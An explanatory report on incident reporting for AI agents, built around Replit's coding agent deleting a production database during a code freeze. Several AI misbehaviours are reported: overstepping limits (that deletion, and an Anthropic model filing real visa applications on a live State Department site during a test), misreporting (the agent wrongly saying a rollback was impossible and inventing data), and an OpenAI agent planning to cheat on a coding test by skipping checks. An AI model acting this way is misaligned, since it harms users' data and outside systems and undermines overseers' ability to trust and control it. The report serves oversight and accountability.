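Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. An agent adding subscription payments to a website might overlook that subscriptions renew, and so leave out the code that charges customers again. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

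Many incidents involve more than one kind of cause. If hidden text on a web page gets an agent to send private data to a stranger, the text is a contextual factor and the lack of a filter is a system factor. When a single cause fits under two headings, Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the one that best suggests a remedy.

### Evidence for the report and for the investigator

Much of the evidence about an agent failure is confidential. Ezell and colleagues would therefore put part of it in the incident report and have companies keep the rest for investigators who ask:

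| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts, such as tool outputs that reveal nothing about the user | Every input and output of the model and the agent's other components, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, settings that are not sensitive | Training and design documents, a log of changes, and access to the same version |
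| Tool information | Each tool's name and version, what it can do and what it can reach | The agent's calls, the tool's responses and errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after |

A change log can show whether a recent update introduced the fault, as when Waymo traced school bus violations to one software release. The agent's reasoning text and actions can help investigators identify all three kinds of cause. After a severe incident, investigators may also need to run the same model version, perhaps at the developer's offices.

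### The Replit deletion as an incident report

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app on Replit, whose coding agent writes and runs software in response to plain-language requests. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this, writing that "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database", according to Fortune (2025).

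Lemkin published screenshots of the agent's messages, but the public accounts do not include an activity log. The report below draws on Fortune, SaaStr's own article, The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), and *Artificial intelligence* from the German technology news site heise.

| Item | What the public accounts establish | Unknown | Who would hold it |
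|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Replit's agent, apparently running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | Exact version and settings | Replit |
| Instructions | A project file barred changes without explicit permission, and Lemkin had ordered a freeze | Full wording, order and times | Lemkin and Replit |
| Permissions | Direct access to the live database, which also served for testing | Whether any command needed approval | Replit |
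| Tool calls | The command `npm run db:push`, according to a later message from the agent | Other commands, their order and their results | Replit |
| Harm | Deletion of 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles | Whether anyone outside SaaStr relied on them | SaaStr |
| Detection | Lemkin noticed when he returned to the project | When the deletion happened, and whether Replit's monitoring caught it | Replit |
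| Recovery | A rollback to an earlier version worked, by 19 July | Whether it restored everything | SaaStr and Replit |

The tool call is the weakest entry. In a message quoted by heise, the agent's explanation for running the command was "I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". If the database already looked empty, an earlier command may have deleted the records, or the agent may have misread the result of a query. Tom's Hardware quotes another message in which the agent reported running "database commands", in the plural. Software tests may also have wiped the records, as they did in the offline reconstruction by Wang and colleagues. The database's log would probably show what happened.

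Replit could choose its main remedy without knowing which command did the damage. The command could reach live records only because development and production shared a database. Replit began separating the two within days, and according to its current documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database (Replit's guide to the two environments).

The instructions are also in dispute. SaaStr's article reports eleven warnings in capital letters against changing code during the freeze. The Register seems to connect those warnings instead with 4,000 records about fictional people that the agent had invented. If The Register is right, the warnings don't show that the agent ignored repeated orders about the live database, though the project file still barred unapproved changes.

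Accounts of the harm differ even more. The software-written summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although the rollback worked. Fortune credits Lemkin with the recovery, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that quotes Fast Company, credits Replit. Heise reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr reports that he had spent more than 100 hours in total before the deletion. The real loss was probably smaller. Heise also reports that the data was real but the app was only a demonstration.

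The agent made recovery harder by telling Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack points out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation, which described how to roll back a database. This is a simpler explanation than SaaStr's, which is that the agent was being deceptive. Replit (2025) announced on 1 August that the agent could now consult the documentation.

In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the missing documentation was a contextual factor, and running a destructive command despite the freeze was an error of decision. Although the shared database could also count as a contextual factor, their rule places it under system factors because Replit could fix it for every customer at once, while Lemkin had not realised that the databases were the same.

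The freeze was only an instruction, and no technical lock enforced it. SaaStr doubted that Replit's new planning mode, which lets the agent discuss a project without changing it, would enforce a freeze either. A report that gave the cause only as "agent disobeyed" would have left out both the shared database and the missing lock.

### Can an agent explain its own actions?

The "panicked" message is poor evidence of why the agent acted. The agent wrote it afterwards, in reply to an angry customer, and a language model can produce a plausible apology from the conversation alone.

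Reasoning text that a model writes before acting is better evidence, but still unreliable. Researchers test it by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. An investigator who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence on the answer.

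*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests checking a reasoning step by replacing it with its opposite. If the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant. In the Replit case, an investigator could change "the database is empty" to "the database is full" in the reasoning text and see whether the model still ran the command. This requires the original text and access to the model, and the public has neither.

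Reasoning text is still worth keeping. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose reasoning showed that it planned to cheat on a coding test by skipping the checks. They also warn that penalising a model for such thoughts in training can lead it to hide them. Investigators can use the text for leads, but should rely on commands and their results to establish what happened.

### Running the event again

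Re-running the same prompt may not reproduce a failure, because a model's output can vary from one run to the next. If the failure has probability p in each run, then over n independent runs:

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

One clean re-run is almost no evidence that an agent is safe. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction, models wiped the records in about half the sessions, so an investigator who ran it once would miss the failure about half the time, and one who ran it five times would miss it about 3% of the time. If a failure happens once in 100 runs, an investigator has about a 5% chance of seeing it in five runs and needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance.

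A successful re-run also has limits. Wang and colleagues, for instance, tested newer models than the one Lemkin used. To reproduce the original event more closely, an investigator needs the same model version, settings, files and database contents.

Replit's product may have saved much of this. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that each checkpoint captures the project's files, its connected databases and the conversation with the agent. But the guide that The Stack quotes warns that a rollback discards later changes to all three. Lemkin may therefore have removed the best evidence from his project when he restored his data, unless Replit had a separate copy. A company should copy the logs before anyone repairs the damage.

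Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web agent whose log records a click on part of a page, but not that the click pressed "approve", which is what the investigator needs to know. The Replit command `npm run db:push` has the same problem. Each project defines `db:push` for itself, so an investigator needs the project's files to work out what the command did.

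### How long to keep logs, and who may read them

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete logs for a default period and extend that period if an investigation needs the logs. They also recommend keeping logs longer where an agent can spend money or use a customer's accounts. In May 2025, according to the terms they cite, Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored.

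Thirty days would have been more than enough for the Replit case, which Lemkin noticed at his next session, but too short for the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests, the first of which was discovered only after about three months.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but only from high-risk systems. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the Act does not specify that logs must cover tool calls or changes to an agent's memory. An attacker who corrupts that memory gradually might go unnoticed for more than six months.

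Keeping logs for longer increases the risk to privacy. A full log of Lemkin's sessions could contain the details of hundreds of executives who had never used Replit. Replacing names with codes helps, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes reverse this. They recommend limiting who can read the logs, recording each access and making any alteration detectable. An agent should not be able to edit its own log, since an attacker who takes control of the agent could use it to hide evidence of the attack.

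Pustozerova and colleagues would go further and leave narrative text out of standardised reports, using only categories broad enough that no company or person could be singled out. That would protect privacy but lose important detail. For example, the category "unauthorised deletion" would not have shown that Replit's testing and live data shared a database. It would be better to give the regulator a full narrative and publish a redacted one.

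A sensible compromise is to delete most logs on a short schedule, but to automatically keep any logs that an incident report concerns. If a customer has opted out of storage by the model's developer, the company that runs the agent would have to keep its own logs.

### A minimum record of ten fields

The following record combines the published proposals with the lessons of the Replit case. No regulator or standards body has adopted it.

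| Field | What to enter | Reason from the Replit case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report number and stage | Initial, follow-up or final, with each answer marked known, estimated or unknown | A follow-up could have corrected "permanent data loss" |
| 2. Times | Start, detection and end of the incident, and who noticed it | The time of the deletion is not public |
| 3. System | Product, model, exact version and settings | The press could name only the "apparent" model |
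| 4. Instructions | The relevant orders, word for word, with times | Accounts disagree about the eleven warnings |
| 5. Access | Data, tools and accounts within the agent's reach, and which actions needed approval | The agent could reach live data during testing |
| 6. Actions | Tool calls in order, with their results | The only command named comes from the agent's own message |
| 7. Safeguards | What should have prevented the harm, whether it was a technical barrier or an instruction, and whether it worked | The freeze had no lock behind it |
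| 8. Harm and recovery | Who and what suffered, whether the damage is permanent, and how anyone repaired it | The rollback greatly reduced the harm |
| 9. Cause and remedy | A narrative, with the agent's own explanation labelled as such, and any changes made | Separate databases addressed one cause but not the missing lock |
| 10. Evidence | Which logs exist, who holds them and until when | A rollback can discard the conversation |

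Nobody could complete all ten fields on the first day. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that an initial report include only what the reporter can reasonably provide, such as the system, the type of harm and a suspected cause. Fields 4 to 7 could follow once someone has examined the logs.

No single party could complete them either. Lemkin knew what he had lost and what he had asked for, while Replit held most of the technical evidence. Both should be able to report under the same incident number, which would also avoid the duplicates that confused NHTSA's staff.

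The same record works for near misses. If a permission check had blocked the deletion, field 8 would record that no data was lost and field 7 would list the check. Engineers could then see which safeguards are worth copying.

### How it compares with other 2026 proposals

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list 17 elements for reports on attacks against agents. Their list is more thorough than the ten fields on where an agent's data came from, who delegated a task to whom, and what several agents wrote to each other. Investigators rarely need all of that for an incident involving a single coding agent, but they would for the Hugging Face attack. Reports on such cases should include these details on an extra page.

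The 17 elements describe the agent and what it did, so a reporter would need another form to record harm and recovery. They also include the authentication tokens the agent used. A working token is effectively a password, so it would be safer to record only whose it was and what it permitted.

The stages and certainty labels in field 1 come from Sidhu and colleagues' template, which covers AI of every kind but fits agents less well. It has a single optional box for both an agent's autonomy and its connections to tools, and its list of intended uses doesn't include coding. A reporter would have to describe Replit's agent as "content generation" or "other", which would make similar cases as hard to find as robots were in the injury records.

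Kumar and colleagues designed their registry for AI agents. They label harm that occurred separately from harm that researchers only demonstrated, and they base autonomy ratings on what the agent did during the incident rather than on marketing claims. They class the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several important commands without approval, but within a task that a user had given it.

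Their experience also shows that outsiders cannot fill in some fields. The extent of the agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487 records. In 390 of them (80%), the sources contain no information on whether any safeguard worked. Fields 5 and 7 will therefore stay mostly blank unless the companies that run the agents fill them in.

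## Which reporting features carry over to software agents

A good form is of little use without rules on which events are reportable, who has to report them, and what the recipient can do about them. Carmakers, factories and airlines have tried several versions of each rule, and some suit software agents better than others.

### Triggers based on actions

California's disengagement rule let companies decide what counted as a disengagement. Because nobody was hurt, the federal crash order did not cover the incident in which a Waymo passed a school bus.

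For agents, a trigger based on actions would avoid much of both problems, because logs record actions. A rule could cover any run in which an agent deleted data without the required approval, spent more than its limit, or logged in to a system outside its task. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case that would fit this kind of trigger. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. Anthropic reported the case voluntarily, but a trigger based on harm would have missed it because the department processed none of the applications.

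People can still disagree about what an agent had permission to do. A user who writes "clean up this project" may or may not want an old database deleted. The rule could treat a deletion as unauthorised unless the settings or the instructions clearly allowed it. That would produce some unnecessary reports, but companies would find it harder to avoid filing necessary ones by arguing that the agent had permission.

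Regulators would also have to decide how to count a fault that repeats, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. The choice can greatly change the total. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching records for 2025, which covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations because a few records described many cases. If one faulty release makes an agent delete data for 500 customers, the company should file one report on the fault and state that it affected 500 runs.

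### Four parties with different parts of the story

Ford learned of a fatal BlueCruise crash from social media, so a duty to report does little if the company never hears of the event. With agents, the knowledge is usually split:

| Party | What it usually knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request and the loss | Which command did the damage |
| Company that runs the agent | Permissions, settings and tool calls | Harm outside its own systems |
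| Model developer | The model version and each request to it | How the requests fit together, and whether an action took effect |
| Outside victim | The damage or intrusion | Whose agent it was |

A model's developer has a limited view of what its customers' agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company cannot reliably group a customer's separate requests into one session, and cannot tell whether the financial trades its model orders are real or simulated. It can follow whole sessions in its own coding agent, Claude Code. The main duty to report should therefore fall on the company that runs the agent, which may or may not be the model's developer.

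That company should also have to search for incidents. If it only has to report the ones it knows about, it has a reason not to look for more. Anthropic found the break-ins that happened during its hacking tests by going back through old records, and a regulator could require a similar search every few months for a set list of actions.

### Runs, tool calls or hours?

Counts of agent incidents need an exposure measure, which the federal crash order lacks. In an invented example, company A's agents answer customers' emails and company B's agents write software. In one month, A's agents make 12 unauthorised deletions in 3 million runs, and B's make 5 in 200,000 runs:

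A: 12 ÷ 3 million = 4 per million runs

B: 5 ÷ 200,000 = 25 per million runs

A has more incidents, but B's rate is about six times as high. With so few events, chance could have noticeably affected both rates. The plausible range is roughly 2 to 7 per million for A and 8 to 58 per million for B, so B's rate is almost certainly higher, but by how much is uncertain.

The choice of unit can reverse this ranking. Suppose A's runs average five tool calls and one minute, while B's average 100 tool calls and half an hour. A's agents can delete live data in 2% of their runs, and B's can in 50%.

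| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions per million runs | 4 | 25 |
| Deletions per million tool calls | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Deletions per 100,000 hours | 24 | 5 |
| Deletions per million runs with access to live data | 200 | 50 |

Developers can easily count tool calls, but incidents per tool call is a flawed measure because most calls could not do much damage. Anthropic studied 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. An agent that reads 50 files before it edits one would look safer per call than an agent that reads two, even if both make the same mistakes. Incidents per hour is flawed too, because a faster model finishes the same work in less time, which raises its rate even though it is no more dangerous.

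For most purposes, the best measure is incidents per run, because a run corresponds roughly to a task someone wanted done. But the longest runs are getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code stayed at about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A company whose customers set longer tasks could see more incidents per run without any change in its software, so it should also report how long its runs last.

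The last row of the table shows why companies have to record permissions:

deletions per run = share of runs with access × deletions per run with access

A's overall deletion rate is low because it rarely gives its agents access to live data (2% × 200 per million = 4 per million). When they have access, they are four times as likely as B's to delete something. A customer would care most about the overall rate, while an engineer would want to fix A's agent, or at least make sure nobody gives it wider access. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm, which for a deletion means a run in which the agent could delete something.

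An incident report can record the permissions an agent had in the run that went wrong, but calculating the incident rate for each level of access also requires the permissions in all the uneventful runs. Airlines have comparable data because flight recorders cover ordinary flights. An AI company could send monthly totals of runs at each level of access without revealing what any customer did. The totals should separate supervised runs from unsupervised ones, because supervision changes as people gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

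Until companies publish such totals, outsiders have to estimate them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining partial sources, such as surveys and census data, and turning to expert estimates if those sources don't provide enough data. If the plausible range still spans more than a factor of 100, they advise giving no estimate. They also compare trends instead of absolute numbers. For example, if reported deletions double in a year while runs quadruple, deletions per run have halved. This works even when most deletions go unreported, as long as the share that people report stays about the same.

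### Which product failed

Statisticians removed brand names from the records of robot deaths, so nobody could use the public data to link deaths caused by the same machine. Waymo, by contrast, traced its school bus problem to one software release.

Agents are harder to identify than cars because one company may supply the model, another the code around it and several more the tools, and each can change its part without telling the others. Ezell and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed a change to the chatbot's standing instructions. A report listing only the model's name and version would have led investigators to examine the wrong part.

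Software has an advantage over factory robots in incident reporting because it can automatically record the version of every component. Existing forms vary in how much they use this capability. Sidhu and colleagues report that the European Commission's draft template has fields for a product's database number and software version, while the OECD's framework puts more weight on how people were using the system. Reports on agents need to identify the product and its version and also describe how people were using it.

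### Who is the pilot?

NASA's reporting system depends on people who know what went wrong, fear punishment and can get some protection by reporting. Four candidates could fill that role for software agents.

Users are often the first to notice harm, as Jason Lemkin was when Replit's agent deleted his database. Users who lose their own data have little to fear from reporting it. An employee who gave an agent too much access to company files has more to lose by reporting, and is more like a pilot in that respect. Users also need somewhere to report. Wei and Heim found that some model developers had no channel for reports of harm, and that existing forms did not always record what had happened.

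Staff at the company that deploys the agent are a better match. They choose its permissions, see its mistakes and may have approved the setting that caused the incident. The developer's staff are just as important for failures before release. For example, the on-call OpenAI employees who let a test continue in June 2026 had information that no outsider could have supplied.

A monitoring system is more like a flight recorder. It can run continuously and doesn't need the protections that human reporters need, but it detects only what its designers thought to look for. The agent could also file reports, an idea that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* develops. For example, it might notice that a tool had returned someone else's data. Its account would need to be checked against the log, because agents' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable.

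AI engineers who report incidents would need different protection from pilots. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's certificate, but AI engineers have no such certificate. They are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit, so Europe's ban on retaliation by employers is the more useful model. Protection from lawsuits may also matter. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

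Gailmard and colleagues suggest also shielding companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent. This is riskier than protecting an individual, because a company can profit from the carelessness it reports. A company should lose the protection if it omits an important fact, as Cruise did when its on-time report to NHTSA left out the worst part of the crash. Victims should still be able to sue using other evidence, much as the FAA can still use radar records against a pilot who has reported to NASA.

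### What would count as a recall?

NHTSA can order a recall, whereas NASA can only send an alert and hope someone responds. But the authority to act is not enough on its own. The FAA could have moved the helicopter route near Washington and did not.

Three remedies for an agent come close to a recall:

| Remedy | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | A recent update caused the fault | Brings back old faults, and does nothing about a badly designed workplace |
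| Narrower permissions | The agent misuses one kind of access | Makes the agent less useful |
| Withdrawal | Nobody understands the fault, or the harm could be severe | Stops all the useful work as well |

Narrowing an agent's permissions is usually the best first step after an incident. A company can do it within hours, before anyone knows why the agent failed. Like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, the restriction is also easier to verify than a claim that the software now behaves better. Ezell and colleagues list excessive access among the causes of agent incidents, and mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that changed the system until the machine no longer worked.

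It is less clear who would require this reporting. Gailmard and colleagues point out that some American agencies, including NHTSA and the FDA, can already act against unsafe products that contain AI. They would send reports about AI in medical devices to the FDA and reports about AI in aviation to NASA. No agency is an obvious recipient for reports about general-purpose coding agents. In October 2026, according to Hoefer, a new White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It then put a senior defence official in charge of designing the reporting process.

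### Where the analogy is weak

A crash happens at a specific time and place, and everyone involved knows about it. An agent that misfiles one invoice in 200 may do more damage over a year than one that deletes a database, without any single event that people would call an incident. Regulators in other fields have partly addressed this problem by defining events short of an accident, such as hard braking or two aircraft passing within 1,500 feet. Logged actions allow similar definitions for agents, but these definitions don't help when every action was permitted and the agent's judgement was poor. Checking a random sample of finished work would reveal far more about those failures than incident reports would.

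Harm can also go unseen, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models did. The best way to find it is to search the logs regularly, as long as the company keeps them and knows what to search for. Sidhu and colleagues add that some widely spread effects may be invisible to both developers and deployers, and can then be detected only through reports from the people affected. Those people may not know they have anything to report. If an agent refuses someone a refund, for example, that person may never learn that the agent misread the policy.

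Shared control of agents is a smaller obstacle to incident reporting than it seems. Many people handle pesticides too, and Wei and Heim describe a large American network that collects reports on them from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state governments. The danger is that every authority designs its own form. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. CSET found that healthcare reporting was fragmented and inconsistent because it lacked a common framework. A shared format for agent incidents would avoid much of this, even if the reports went to different agencies.

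Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a much harder problem. Their developers receive no data from most copies and cannot roll them back. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that people had downloaded or deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang consider this experiment more worrying than OpenAI's escaped models.

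A business that runs an open-weight agent can still keep logs and report incidents, so the duty to do so should depend on how a company uses an agent, not on where the model came from. For incidents involving hobbyists, or criminals, who will not report, the authorities would have to rely on victims and security researchers. Public warnings would have to replace recalls. Warnings can work on a large scale. Gailmard and colleagues report that a pilot scheme run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA notified more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems, which led to over 3 million of those weaknesses being fixed.

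The last difference is that some agent failures are caused by attackers, who can read a published report and copy the method. Aviation hazards such as terrain do not adapt in this way. Wei and Heim therefore separate security incidents, where sharing details is risky, from safety incidents, where sharing them is essential. Software companies already have a procedure for security incidents, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details after the repair. Attacks also distort trends, because a rise in incidents may mean only that more people are attempting them. Regulators should count attacks separately. That would still leave plenty to learn from, since most of the harm in ordinary use in the cases that Wang and colleagues sorted involved no attacker.

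### Too many reports

AI-found security flaws are an example of what can happen when software produces reports faster than people can handle them. Anthropic's Glasswing project uses a model called Mythos Preview to look for flaws in other organisations' software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that by November 2026, a review by the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the project's public ledger and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

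Some of the reports were also wrong or redundant. VulnCheck counted 202 fixes across 113 software projects and found that withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumbered the fixes. It cites Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used program curl. Mythos reported five flaws in curl, and one was a real vulnerability.

The number of fixes understates what the project achieved, since maintainers may have fixed flaws that aren't recorded in the ledger. Large companies also seem to cope much better than volunteers. Anthropic notes that one release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. A new regulator would probably cope more like the volunteers than like Palo Alto Networks, at least in its first years.

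Including near misses could greatly increase the number of agent reports. As a rough illustration, suppose a country's agents complete a billion runs a year and cause harm in four per million. That gives 4,000 incidents, fewer than half the reports NHTSA expects each year under the crash order. If near misses were 300 times as common, the upper estimate from medicine, there would be 1.2 million of them. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take 300,000 hours, the work of about 150 full-time staff, which is probably more than NHTSA's whole defects office has.

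Sampling would make this manageable. Companies could send totals for each type of near miss and full reports on a random one in a thousand, which would leave 1,200 to read. The regulator should choose the sample, because a company could otherwise pick its most flattering cases. The chance of seeing a particular pattern at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

where n is the number of near misses that fit the pattern. A pattern that occurs 3,000 times has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample, but one that occurs 100 times has only about a 10% chance. Sampling therefore suits common, mild events. Companies should report every severe incident in full, as well as any event that fits none of the usual types.

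Deadlines can reflect severity in the same way. This is one possible arrangement:

| Event | First report |
|---|---|
| The agent is still causing harm, or nobody can stop it | Within 24 hours |
| Permanent loss, or entry into an outsider's system, that has ended | Within 5 days |
| Harm that someone has fully repaired | Monthly |
| Near misses | Quarterly totals and a random sample |

A 24-hour report makes sense only if someone at the receiving agency is on duty to read it, as NHTSA's abandoned one-day deadline showed. The company should have to preserve its logs immediately in every case, since many are deleted after 30 days.

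Software could do some of the sorting, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* includes filters for spurious reports in its design. A filter trained on familiar failures might discard reports of new ones, so staff should also read a sample of what it rejects.

### Proposals that borrow from other industries

Wei and Heim made the broadest comparison, covering nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine have more than the kind of independent databases that AI mostly relies on. They suggest that several systems, each for a different group of people, would capture more than a single system would.

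They are also unsure that NASA's aviation system would work for AI. NASA ran a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Their staff almost never belong to unions, which help run some of the airlines' programmes. Regulators who cooperate closely with companies might also become too friendly with them.

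*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack aviation's specialist investigators. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes this as a legal gap too, because Europe's rules do not require an independent investigation even after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

Other proposals differ mainly in how much they would compel:

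| Proposal | Who would have to report |
|---|---|
| Robusto's national reporting hub | Nobody |
| Gailmard and colleagues' two-part system | The main developers, at first only for severe events |
| Two CSET researchers' scheme, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it | Those responsible for AI systems, for all incidents and near misses |

*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) is a proposal to Congress written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A voluntary hub would be the easiest of the three to pass. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar practical point, that reporting systems in general can give regulation a starting point without necessarily adding other requirements. Gailmard and colleagues, who reviewed 11 existing systems, want regular reviews of which events companies must report. They cite a drug safety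 programme that began with a few kinds of event and expanded once its infrastructure had matured.

Evasion is a more serious problem for mandatory reporting than the usual objections of cost and overwhelming the regulator, which sampling and starting with a narrow scope would reduce. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited unclear NHTSA requirements by denying that faults were safety-related, in one case before recalling vehicles for the same fault. Companies that fear lawsuits may also deliberately keep fewer records. A reporting law for agents would need to specify which logs companies must keep, or it could leave investigators with less evidence than before.

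Mandatory reporting can still change behaviour. Kesari's research on data breaches, which Wei and Heim cite, also found that requiring breaches to be reported to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) similarly argues that outside scrutiny would push less cautious AI companies to invest more in safety.

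Voluntary schemes miss the companies that most need watching, because careless developers have the least reason to join. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report. Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications shows that some will voluntarily report embarrassing events, but nobody knows how many similar events other companies have not disclosed. A law could therefore require companies to report a short list of serious actions and protect anyone who voluntarily reports other incidents.
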